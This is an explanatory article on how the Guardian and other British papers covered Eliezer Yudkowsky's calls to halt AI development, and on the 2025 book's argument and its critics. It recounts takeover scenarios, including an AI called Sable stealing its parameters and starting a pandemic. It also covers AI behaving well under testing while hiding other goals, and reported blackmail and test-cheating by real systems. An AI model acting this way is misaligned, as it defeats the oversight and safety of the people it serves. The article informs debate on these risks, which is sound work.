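# The Guardian's coverage of Eliezer Yudkowsky and calls to halt AI development

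## Yudkowsky's 2023 call to shut down large AI training runs

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and artificial intelligence researcher who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Since 2023 he has argued that governments must stop the largest AI projects worldwide, because he expects one of them to kill every human. The Guardian, a British daily newspaper, included him in a feature in February 2024, and in September 2025 it reviewed the book that he and his colleague Nate Soares wrote about this danger. Any judgement of that coverage has to start from what he proposed, which is easy to get wrong. Within two days of the proposal's first appearance in March 2023, one outlet had attributed to him a threat he never made.

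TIME's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* page describes him as a decision theorist who has worked since 2001 on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. His early writing on self-improving machines influenced the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, whose title refers to AI that substantially surpasses humans at nearly every mental task. No such system existed in 2023, and Yudkowsky's argument is about what would happen if somebody built one. He regards such AI as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

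Yudkowsky's proposal targets training runs, in which developers of a modern AI system start with a very large set of numerical parameters, feed in data, and let a program adjust the numbers repeatedly until the output improves. The finished system can be very capable even though nobody wrote its behaviour line by line or chose the individual numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers what it will do in a new situation. The biggest runs also need datacenters full of GPUs, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. Governments can count and inspect chips and buildings, so someone who wants to stop superintelligence might target the hardware.

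### The pause letter

Yudkowsky published his call in reply to a milder one. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with AI, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a language model, that same month. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside auditors to enforce. The signatories said they were not asking for a pause on AI development in general.

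Some of their reasons, such as propaganda and the automation of jobs, had little to do with extinction. But they also asked whether people should build nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories at the letter's launch, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, also signed. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, appears first in the Future of Life Institute's sample of prominent signatories. The total has since passed 31,000. The Future of Life Institute (2023) admitted on 31 March that the letter had spread on social media before its planned release and that people had maliciously added false names to the early list.

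Yudkowsky did not sign the letter calling for a six-month pause. He explained why on 29 March in a TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He respected the signatories and thought a six-month pause was better than nothing, but he thought they were "asking for too little". They had written about "human-competitive" AI, whereas he was worried about what would come after AI reached that level. He also thought the safety problem would take decades to solve.

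### Why he expected extinction

In the op-ed, Yudkowsky argued that a lab will at some point build an AI smarter than any human, and that it may cross the critical line without noticing because nobody can calculate in advance where the line is. He wrote that nobody knows how to make such a system care about people, or about sentient life at all. He thought this was possible in principle, but that it would take new scientific insight, careful preparation, and probably a kind of AI other than today's "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers".

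A system that is indifferent to humans, rather than hateful, would still have uses for the matter they are made of. If its aims conflicted with theirs, Yudkowsky expected the humans to lose completely. He compared the contest to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, a program far stronger than any human player. He also argued that a system that starts out inside a computer would not stay confined there, because laboratories already make proteins to order from emailed DNA sequences, and an AI could use those laboratories to build artificial life forms.

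He then argued that humanity would get no second try, because nobody would survive the first serious failure of a superintelligence to learn from it, as engineers in other fields learn from theirs. More than sixty years had passed between the first proposals for artificial intelligence and the systems of 2023, and he thought that making superintelligence safe, meaning only that it would not kill everyone, could easily take half as long. He saw no adequate plan for doing so. OpenAI intended to have a future AI do the alignment work, and DeepMind, he wrote, had no plan at all. By his account, many researchers privately feared a catastrophe but assumed that others would carry on if they quit, so he wanted the rest of humanity to step in.

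How good is the argument? Its first half is hard to dismiss, since Yudkowsky was right that developers could not read a system's goals out of its parameters. The move from there to near-certain death needs more than the op-ed supplies. The chess comparison shows that the stronger player wins, but it takes for granted that the two sides are playing against each other. The claim about second tries likewise assumes that weaker systems won't fail in ways that teach engineers what they need before the stakes become total. Yudkowsky's reply, as far as the op-ed contains one, is that the dangerous threshold is invisible, so a lab cannot know which system is the last safe one to learn from. That is a reason for caution. It falls short of showing that extinction is "the obvious thing that would happen", and he offered no estimate or experiment to close the gap. (He and Soares argued the case at length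 only in the 2025 book.)

### What he proposed

Set beside the letter, the op-ed asks for a different kind of policy.

| | Pause letter | Yudkowsky's op-ed |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | At least six months | Indefinite |
| Reach | All AI labs | The whole world, including governments and militaries |
| What stops | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All large training runs, and the large GPU clusters behind them |
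| Computing power | Oversight and tracking of large pools | A ceiling for every training run, which falls over the years; tracking of every GPU sold |
| Enforcement | A government moratorium if labs do not act quickly | Multinational agreements, and in the last resort an airstrike on a datacenter in a country outside them |

The ceiling would have to fall because researchers keep finding more efficient training algorithms. A fixed amount of computing power therefore produces a stronger system each year, so a limit that was safe at first would stop being safe.

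Yudkowsky considered one exception, for AI that works only on biology and biotechnology, is never trained on text from the internet, and isn't advanced enough to talk or plan. He wanted to leave room for research on raising human intelligence, which he thought was more likely to go well than building a very smart machine. He was ready to drop the exception if it complicated matters even slightly.

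He gave no figure for the ceiling, named no body to check compliance, and did not say what would have to be true before training could resume. He did say that if the United States went first, China would need to see that the Americans were trying to prevent a shared disaster and not seeking an advantage. The proposal is thin as a draft treaty and works better as a statement of what he thought survival would require. He seems to have meant it that way, since two days later he wrote that he did not expect anyone to adopt it and added, "I expect that we all die."

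### The airstrike passage

Most of the anger was about a few lines on enforcement. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, governments should be "less scared of a shooting conflict between nations" than of a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also asked diplomats to make explicit that preventing extinction by AI should rank as "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and that allied nuclear powers should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs.

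The airstrike Yudkowsky described would target a datacenter. He said the allies should accept the danger of nuclear war, but did not say who might start it.

Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* said that Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching the new technology". The op-ed contains no such threat. The article also turned his ceiling on computing power into a ceiling on "power draw", or electricity use. Its headline is more defensible than its second paragraph, since he did rank extinction by AI as worse than a full nuclear exchange, and it quoted the disputed lines at length, so an attentive reader could catch the mistake. Futurism quoted the airstrike line correctly but introduced his demand to "just shut it all down" with "by any means necessary", a phrase he did not use and which suggests that he set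 no limits.

Yudkowsky answered in two notes. On 30 March he responded to the accusation that he had called for violence. He argued that all law ultimately rests on force, and that enforcing a treaty may mean sanctions or war. He said he had stated this openly so that honest opponents could argue that those consequences were unacceptable. He also distinguished lawful from unlawful force and rejected unlawful force.

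In his note of 31 March, Yudkowsky clarified that he meant the allies should destroy the datacenter even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate with them. He was not calling for the allies to use nuclear weapons first, and he wrote that the taboo against first use still made sense to him. Announcing the policy in advance was meant to deter other countries. If Russia, for example, believed that the allies would back down, it might build the cluster, and both sides would then end up in a war that neither had expected.

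This refutes the claim that he wanted to threaten countries with nuclear attack, which had no basis in the text. He was less convincing when he insisted that any plain reading would have made his meaning clear, because he had to add the words "initiated by the other country" to his own sentence to clarify it. The original sentence also came directly after a line ranking AI above nuclear war, so a reader could misread it in good faith.

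The serious criticisms still stand. Yudkowsky conceded that most international agreements bind only the states that sign them, and that an alliance that declares it will bomb a non-signatory is doing something extraordinary. This conflicts with his note of the day before, which compared the airstrikes to police enforcing a law. A state that never joined the treaty has not broken it, so the comparison is weakest in the case the airstrike line describes. He cited Israel's 1981 attack on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, as a precedent, but Iraq, unlike China and Russia, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

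Apart from the misquotation, Vice made a similar objection. The reporter argued that an airstrike by the United States or China on the other's soil would start a war, "full stop", and that no great power would talk another out of AI research. Deterrence partly answers this, because nobody has to carry out a threat that works. But the threat works only if the other government believes it, and a government that thinks the extinction argument is nonsense may well doubt that anyone would risk nuclear war over it.

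The two sides disagree about how likely superintelligence is to kill everyone. To someone who thinks it almost certainly will, a modest risk of nuclear war is worth taking, since some people would survive even that. The reporter thought the danger imaginary. He called the AI systems of the day "stochastic parrots", a phrase for programs that recombine text without understanding it, and contrasted them with nuclear weapons, which exist. He was judging the models of March 2023, while Yudkowsky was writing about systems nobody had built yet, so on this point the two were largely talking about different things.

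### The White House question and the one-sentence statement

On 30 March, the day after the op-ed appeared, Fox News correspondent Peter Doocy raised it at a White House press briefing. He asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether the government would regulate AI as the letter's signatories wanted. He then cited an expert from MIRI who said that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she would agree that this "does not sound good". The White House transcript records laughter. "It sounds crazy," Doocy said. "But is it?" Jean-Pierre replied that a "comprehensive process" was under way and pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles from October 2022 on matters such as data privacy and algorithmic discrimination.

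Doocy also asked whether President Biden was worried that AI could become self-aware, although Yudkowsky had written that none of the danger depends on whether machines are conscious. The exchange made Yudkowsky's warning briefly famous, but the administration committed to nothing. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* identified him as the expert in question and quoted his demand for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium. The network's reporters also asked the National Security Council for comment but had received none after more than 24 hours.

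Two months later, a similar warning drew much more prominent support but included no policy proposal. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to show how many experts took those risks seriously. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Bengio and his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of three leading labs, also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

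The one-sentence statement made it much harder to dismiss the fear of extinction by AI as one man's obsession, but it gave less support to Yudkowsky's other beliefs. A person can call a risk a global priority while thinking it fairly unlikely, and the statement doesn't mention training runs. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei could all sign it and keep building the larger models that Yudkowsky wanted governments to forbid.

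## How the Guardian and other British papers reported extinction warnings up to 2024

British newspapers had been writing about AI and existential risk for more than fifteen years when Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed that statement. The best-known people they quoted were physicists, philosophers and entrepreneurs. Brigitte Nerlich (2023) searched a newspaper database on 8 June 2023 for *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, a post on a University of Nottingham blog. Her search for "existential risk" together with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" found more than 2,000 English-language articles, which she narrowed to about 200 from UK newspapers, the first of them from 2007.

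Five of the articles Nerlich cites appeared in the Guardian. In January 2015 the paper quoted the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt, who argued that even a fairly dumb program could become an existential risk at a large enough scale, much as Ebola and HIV do harm without thinking. Nerlich considered him a lone voice in increasingly alarmist coverage. In June 2016 Tim Adams wrote about Bostrom, who compared humanity, faced with machines that design still cleverer machines, to small children playing with a bomb. Guardian readers could have met a good part of Yudkowsky's argument in that article. In August 2017 the paper reported that Elon Musk and 115 other specialists wanted a ban on autonomous weapons, and added that AI's larger destructive potential seemed distant. In April 2020 it introduced Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who rated unaligned AI as a likelier cause of existential catastrophe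 than climate change. On 30 May 2023 it reported the Center for AI Safety's statement.

Nerlich found Bostrom and the astronomer Martin Rees prominent over many years, Stephen Hawking and Musk from the mid-2010s, and Geoffrey Hinton and Sam Altman in 2023. She does not mention Yudkowsky, although she searched ten weeks after his TIME op-ed, which suggests that he did not stand out in British coverage of "existential risk". The papers may still have covered him. Nerlich quoted only a few dozen of her 200 items and warned that her post "only scratches the surface", and her search would have missed articles about extinction or doom that did not use her exact phrase. She also remarked that when she began drafting she knew the word "alignment" only from car tyres, so the technical problem at the centre of Yudkowsky's case had apparently made little impression even on someone who regularly searches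 the British press.

### The front pages of May 2023

In a column for YouGov, the broadcaster John Humphrys quoted three front-page headlines about the Center for AI Safety's statement. The Daily Mail ran "AI could wipe out humanity", and The Guardian ran "Risk of extinction should be global priority". He quoted The Times as "AI pioneers face extinction", where "face" may be his slip for "fear".

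These headlines framed the story differently. The Guardian kept close to the signatories' own words and stressed what governments ought to do, while the Mail stressed the catastrophe. The difference is small, though, because all three papers put the story on their front page and the Guardian's headline doesn't indicate that anyone disputed the risk.

The distortion was clearer a week later, when the Times led with a warning from Matt Clifford, an adviser to the prime minister, that AI could be powerful enough to "kill many humans" within two years. Clifford was annoyed enough to post parts of the transcript. In his full answer, which Church Times' *Press* (2023) reproduced, he said that nobody knew, that two years was at the extreme end of expert predictions, and that some credible people expected decades. Nerlich writes that many newspapers repeated the two-year warning, but she does not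 say whether or how the Guardian did.

### What the press studies counted

One week's headlines are too little evidence to judge a newspaper by, so larger counts matter. The oldest is *An Industry-Led Debate*, a factsheet by Brennen and Nielsen from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism. It examined 760 articles from 2018, four years before ChatGPT, spanning eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). A third relied on industry sources, six times as many as relied on government, and 12% mentioned Musk. Left-leaning outlets stressed ethics and discrimination, while right-leaning ones stressed economics and geopolitics. Neither the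 institute's summary nor the press release names the six outlets, so they do not establish that the Guardian was in the sample.

Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, collected 671 British headlines from January to May 2023 that contained terms such as "AI" or "ChatGPT", including 97 from the Guardian. They identified recurring themes and assigned each headline to one. The monthly total rose from 38 to 195 over the period, and the Guardian's rose from 7 to 29. The four outlets with the most headlines compare as follows.

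| Outlet | Headlines | Impending danger | Explanation | Benefits of AI | Misuse and failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 97 | 32% | 37% | 5% | 14% |
| Independent | 166 | 33% | 33% | 9% | 19% |
| Telegraph | 132 | 34% | 26% | 14% | 11% |
| Times | 109 | 47% | 19% | 15% | 0% |
| Whole sample | 671 | 37% | 26% | 13% | 11% |

The Guardian ran a slightly smaller share of headlines about the dangers of AI than the British press as a whole, and a far smaller share than the Times. Only the Daily Mail had a lower share, and it contributed just over 30 headlines in all. But the Guardian was also the outlet least likely to run a headline about something good that AI could do. Its most common type of headline just described a product or a change to it.

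Roe and Perkins don't say how many of the Guardian's 31 danger headlines were about extinction. Their danger category is broad enough to include a Daily Mail headline about robots putting a quarter of jobs at risk. At most 32% of the Guardian's headlines were therefore about extinction, and the true share could be much lower. The two researchers also sorted the headlines by their own judgement, and a headline can misrepresent its article. Their data end on the day of the Center for AI Safety's statement, so they miss most of the reaction to it.

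Roe and Perkins found few significant political differences between papers, but suggested that left-leaning outlets such as the Guardian tended to focus on ethical problems, citing headlines about misuse and failures. Their figures hardly support this, since the right-leaning Daily Mail had a higher share of such headlines (23%) than the Guardian. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, noted the contrast with the 2018 finding, but their test of political slant covers only American outlets. Roe and Perkins also cite the 2018 factsheet for the claim that British news concentrated on sensational existential threats, whereas the Reuters Institute's own summary emphasises business news.

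*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) is the fullest measure of how coverage changed after ChatGPT. It covers 5,846 articles from 18 heavily visited English-language news sites, including the Guardian's, published in the six months on either side of the chatbot's launch in November 2022. Software labelled each sentence that mentioned AI by the kind of situation it described, such as a warning with a speaker and a topic, and the researchers compared how often each kind occurred before and after the launch. Media attention rose tenfold, experts and political leaders became more central, and writers associated AI more closely with danger. Because these results pool American, British and Indian sites, they describe the market in which the Guardian was competing but do not show how much the Guardian's own coverage changed.

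### Doubters in the Guardian's pages

Only one of the studies specifically selected articles that dealt with extinction and similar themes. In *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, Horváthová (2025) searched British newspapers from 30 November 2022 to 30 May 2023 and kept 196 relevant articles. The Guardian and its Sunday sister paper, the Observer, together published 30 of them, just behind the Daily Mail (32) and the Independent (31). Most of the 196 mentioned the danger only in passing.

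Horváthová then analysed five articles closely, asking what language each used, whom it quoted and whose interests it served. The only Guardian article among them is an opinion piece by the novelist and essayist Stephen Marche, published on 15 May 2023 and headlined "The apocalypse isn't coming. We must resist cynicism and fear about AI". Marche called talk of human extinction silly and a distraction. He compared the fear to religious belief and to earlier hype about cryptocurrency and WeWork, and argued that prophecies of doom work as advertising for technology companies. Horváthová found that his was the only one of the five articles that seriously questioned the motives of the people giving the warnings.

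The advertising argument has some force against executives who describe their own product as dangerously powerful, but it applies poorly to Yudkowsky. He doesn't sell an AI system, and he wants governments to shut down the training runs that AI companies depend on.

Horváthová concluded that the British press sensationalised extinction and relied on a few industry voices, chiefly Musk, Altman and Hinton. Her five articles are too few to support that conclusion about a whole national press, and the only one from the Guardian contradicts the claim of sensationalism. She acknowledges that she approached the subject as a left-wing critic of "distant apocalyptic futures". She also wrongly names Bostrom as the founder of the Future of Life Institute.

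Marche did not speak for the whole paper. Humphrys cites a Guardian column from about the same time in which Jonathan Freedland called artificial general intelligence, a machine able to set its own goals, a "category leap" and reported that many experts thought it was only a matter of time. In October 2023 the paper published Johana Bhuiyan's article "How the UK's emphasis on apocalyptic AI risk helps business", which Horváthová cites in support of her own suspicions. The Guardian therefore published the warning itself, a column that took it seriously, and pieces by at least two writers who asked who profited from it.

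### Whether extinction stories crowd out present harms

Marche's word "distraction" expresses the common complaint that readers who worry about extinction will worry less about biased software, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Participants read five headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated what AI could cause, how likely various outcomes were, or how serious they would be.

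People who read the extinction headlines thought AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The rise was about a quarter of a point in both experiments that used a five-point scale. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, these readers also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms, though this effect weakened when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test. In every group of the final experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

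For British readers, the evidence is slightly less reassuring than the paper's title suggests. Only the second experiment included people in the UK, who made up 1,500 of its 3,000 participants, and it was the only one to show any sign of distraction. After reading about extinction, people rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This may well be noise, since the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the third experiment, which was larger but entirely American. Participants read real headlines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times, not Guardian copy.

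*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also finds the distraction claim largely unsupported, since attention to current harms held steady or grew while talk of extinction spread. However, the complaint is also about institutions, and surveys of individual readers cannot settle that part. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against a simple effect on individuals, but treats the effect on regulators' attention, research funding and public agendas as an open question.

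Roe and Perkins found that fewer than a third of the Guardian's AI headlines in early 2023 concerned danger of any sort, so extinction is unlikely to have dominated its AI coverage. But a count of headlines gives a front-page story the same weight as a short item inside, so the extinction warnings may have been more conspicuous than one would expect from their number.

### Yudkowsky in the Guardian, and the paper's critics

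None of these surveys and studies mentions a Guardian report on the TIME op-ed. The Guardian may still have published one, since none of the researchers was trying to list coverage of a particular person.

The Guardian's direct coverage of Yudkowsky that can be dated is from 2024. In February, the paper published a feature that included him, but its text was not available for this account. On 21 March, the Guardian's podcast series about AI, Black Box, devoted an episode to him titled "Shut it down?", which turns the demand in his TIME headline into a question. The episode's listing shows that the paper's journalists were interested in him a year after the op-ed, but not who answered him on the programme or whether the presenter described the airstrike passage more accurately than Vice had. The feature and the episode are the most likely places to find out how the paper presented him and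 his proposal.

Online reactions to one article give some evidence of how people close to the field saw the Guardian's reporting that year. The article was about the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom had directed. The reactions came from readers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has close ties to research on AI risk. One called the article ill-informed and was surprised to find its tone in the Guardian. This reader objected to its frequent mentions of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur convicted of fraud, and wanted a balanced reply about people such as Ord, who live modestly and give much of their salary away. Another thought the article was a string of barely connected anecdotes and doubted that it would persuade anybody. A third chose not to open it and guessed which critics it would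 quote.

These complaints came from members of a movement that had just received bad press, and one of them had not read the piece. They identified no factual error, and they objected more to the Guardian's portrayal of effective altruism than to anything it had written about AI. The first reader thought the Guardian's editors might not realise how many of their own values the movement shared, and hoped a good rebuttal would persuade them.

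## The 2025 book's case for a halt, and the objections to it

Yudkowsky's TIME op-ed was too short to support a prediction of near-certain extinction. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the full argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out on 16 September 2025 (subtitled *The Case Against Superintelligent AI* in Britain). They wrote it for people new to the subject and answered many objections in an online supplement.

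They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques" and present knowledge, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) notes that they are not worried about any existing system and spend little time forecasting dates.

They have expressed different degrees of confidence. Soares told the writer Yascha Mounk that everyone dying was "the most likely outcome". MIRI's *The Problem*, a separate statement of the same case, puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively and soon. Yudkowsky once told a New York Times columnist that the columnist had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI, a figure Kraus considers premature.

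### The argument in five steps

1. Developers grow AI systems and do not craft them, which is the op-ed's point about unreadable parameters. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but not how its DNA will turn into behaviour.
2. Training favours systems that pursue goals. By "wanting", the two authors mean only what the chess program Stockfish does when it defends its pieces and lays traps: it behaves as if it wanted to win. A system needs to work around obstacles and keep going if it is to finish long tasks in a surprising world, so developers who reward success also reward persistence.
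3. Developers cannot choose the goals that result. Evolution favoured humans who survived and reproduced, but what humans got was a taste for sugar and fat, which stopped being a good guide to nutrition once they invented junk food. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to leave an AI with similar stand-ins for whatever its developers rewarded. Testing may not expose them, because a system too weak to take over has reason to behave well whatever its goals are.
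4. A superintelligence with other goals would take the resources humans need. More energy, matter and control help with almost any goal, so it would not have to hate anyone. MIRI adds that humans could threaten it by building a rival, and that heat and waste from self-replicating machinery might make the Earth uninhabitable within months.
5. Humans would lose. MIRI asks readers to picture a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than normal people and so do about two centuries of work every week. (MIRI concedes that slow experiments would hold them back somewhat.)

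Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how humans would lose, and they use Stockfish again to explain why they don't need to. An amateur playing against it at chess can't predict its moves, since anyone who could would play as well as it does, but he can still predict that he will lose. For the same reason, they argue, being unable to name the weapon a superintelligence would use is no reason to feel safe. As an illustration, they spend three chapters on a story in which an AI called Sable steals a copy of its own parameters, starts a pandemic and builds microscopic factories.

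The chess comparison is a good answer to someone who demands to know exactly how AI would cause human extinction, but it is much weaker as evidence that humans would lose. People expect Stockfish to win because it has beaten strong players in many games, under fixed rules and from equal positions. In a conflict with an AI, humans would start with control of almost all the resources, including the power stations that the AI's computers depend on. Even a very strong chess player loses if they start with too few pieces, and nobody knows how large a disadvantage a superintelligence could overcome.

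### The proposed halt

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments must halt large-scale general AI development everywhere. They allow a possible exception for narrow systems such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. The op-ed has a similar exception for biology.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which the book's authors published on its website, includes the figures and the enforcing body that the op-ed lacked. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Developers would have to report runs above 10²² to a new International Superintelligence Agency, which could refuse or pause them, while smaller runs would need no permission. The agency's council could make exceptions by a two-thirds vote for technologies such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

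GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, according to MIRI's *Summary* of a related proposal, so the ceiling is less than a tenth of GPT-4's total. The pause letter, by contrast, would have let labs keep training systems up to GPT-4's level.

The hardware rules are equally strict. Collier reports in *More Was Possible* that the book proposes making it illegal to own more than eight of the best GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring, at a time when the largest training runs used tens of thousands. The draft treaty raises the limit to sixteen, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

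The halt also covers research, which the op-ed did not propose to restrict. Article VIII of the draft restricts work on better training methods, more efficient AI chips, and kinds of AI other than machine learning. The reason is that algorithms keep improving, which was also the reason for the falling ceiling proposed in 2023.

In November 2025, MIRI's governance researchers published a fuller version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The agreement would postpone superintelligence for "potentially decades", starting with the United States and China, with other countries joining later. It includes a more cautious form of the op-ed's airstrike proposal. According to MIRI, members could use sanctions and, in an emergency or after exhausting the alternatives, "targeted cyber or military action". They would have to explain their actions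 publicly and stop once the dangerous project stopped. This is far more like a policy than the op-ed was, but members could still attack a state that never signed, so that objection to the op-ed still applies.

Collier says that mainstream AI safety organisations think such policies are impossible to implement and would wreck the world economy. She also argues that the chip limits follow from very specific beliefs, such as that the danger will come from a single AI which no other system can monitor or counter. Someone who fears AI but doubts those beliefs could reasonably want a much looser treaty.

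### Would the goals be alien?

Kraus, who reviewed the book for the American national-security site Lawfare, thinks the authors leave three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. The first concerns the claim that developers cannot choose an AI's goals.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) attack the comparison with evolution that claim relies on. Natural selection can alter only the genome, which doesn't contain what an animal learns during its life. Training adjusts every parameter of a network directly, so they think it is closer to the way a brain learns. A child raised where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest, for example, will very likely think so too. Kraus adds that no engineer could ever pause evolution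 and run tests.

MIRI grants that training is much less random than natural selection, but holds that both find simple solutions first and build on them. In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares also list misbehaviour by real systems, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and a chatbot calling itself "MechaHitler". They say a theory of alien drives predicts such behaviour. Barnett and colleagues reply that every item on the list is distinctly human.

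The critics are right about the list. However, a commenter on their essay pointed out that a superintelligent human with selfish preferences could also bring disaster, so an AI's goals need not be alien to be dangerous. The example of the child shows less than it seems to, because the child grows up to live among the people who taught him. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about what a system does once it has powers that nobody had during its training.

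Collier has another complaint about the book's use of modern AI. In 2006 Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would write AI by hand, and he already expected it to end up with alien values, because rapid self-improvement would warp whatever values it started with. If he still thinks so, it matters little that developers now grow their systems through training. She expects him to reply that how people build an AI makes no essential difference. That would be consistent, but it would mean that the chapter on training isn't the main support for his conclusion, and a new reader can't know that.

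Kraus thinks the best reason for optimism is that people could use AI to speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve the problem would itself be too dangerous to trust, and that humans "simply can't tell" which proposed solutions are right. Kraus finds it hard to rule out systems clever enough to help and still safe enough to use. Yudkowsky and Soares's reply seems too sweeping, since an AI could be useful without solving the whole problem.

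There is less argument about resources. One old objection is that a superintelligence would do better to trade with humans than to kill them, since in economics even a party that is better at everything can gain by trading with a weaker one. MIRI answers that this fails when the stronger party gains more by taking over, citing horses, which people stopped keeping for work once they had cars. Collier thinks some of the book's replies to such objections are good, but she complains that the whole exchange could have taken place in 2008.

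### One try

The book keeps the op-ed's claim that humanity gets no second try at alignment. Collier argues that this claim depends on fast takeoff, a sudden jump from AI that is weaker than humans to AI that is far stronger, and that the book barely states this premise. By her count, it gets two sentences in the introduction. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has spent years there. If progress stays gradual, Collier says, engineers will have more than one try.

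Yudkowsky told her that his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff. The supplement argues by analogy that people who try to enslave young dragons will burn when the dragons are grown, however fast they grow. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody can learn anything from them. They point to Microsoft, which is too powerful for anyone simply to switch off but far too weak to conquer the world. They expect AI to pass through a similar middle stage, in which people can find faults and fix them, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

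The LessWrong forum comments on *The Problem* contain a better version of this dispute. A critic of the dragon story argued that a difference between two situations matters only if it is relevant. A machine built in America, for example, usually works in Australia. The critic agreed that some risk always remains but did not think the story showed that failure was likely. A defender asked readers to imagine that two dozen things change between the last AI that cannot kill its makers and the first that can. In this scenario, keen engineers see early signs of twelve changes and guess six more, which leaves six that nobody prepared for. The critic still wanted to know which specific changes would make the safety measures fail.

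Paul Christiano, an AI researcher quoted in the same discussion, drew what seems the most useful distinction here. He agreed that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but disagreed that they can learn nothing from earlier failures. So Yudkowsky can make his case without assuming a fast takeoff, as he says, but only if he shows that the lessons from those failures mostly won't carry over. The book argues this by analogy to space probes and nuclear reactors, but these analogies support serious worry better than near-certainty.

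### Would humans lose?

To answer his second question, Kraus goes through the story of Sable and finds an obstacle at almost every step. Better security at AI companies would make it harder for Sable to steal its parameters, better security at laboratories would make it harder to start a pandemic, and cheap language models could check Sable's outputs for signs of a plot. Sable might also need a long time to invent new weapons, and by then there could be billions of other capable AI agents, some of them on the human side.

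Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would need very few experiments, because it would simulate what it could and use the first experiments to build faster laboratories. They also think humans would be unable to steer the other agents either, so the machines might well cooperate with one another and leave humans out. This second reply assumes that alignment has failed everywhere, and it no longer holds if developers can align even some of their systems fairly well. Much of the dispute about who would win therefore depends on the dispute about goals.

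Kraus's third question is about the world around the AI. In the scenario, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, yet its makers do no real safety testing and nobody suspects that an AI caused the plague. Kraus found this seriously implausible in a world with such capable AI. When real AI agents got loose in the summer of 2026, the companies and outside researchers traced the trouble to AI and investigated it.

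The authors answer in the supplement that "humanity isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus remarks that such a sweeping statement would need its own book.

### The charge that nothing could refute it

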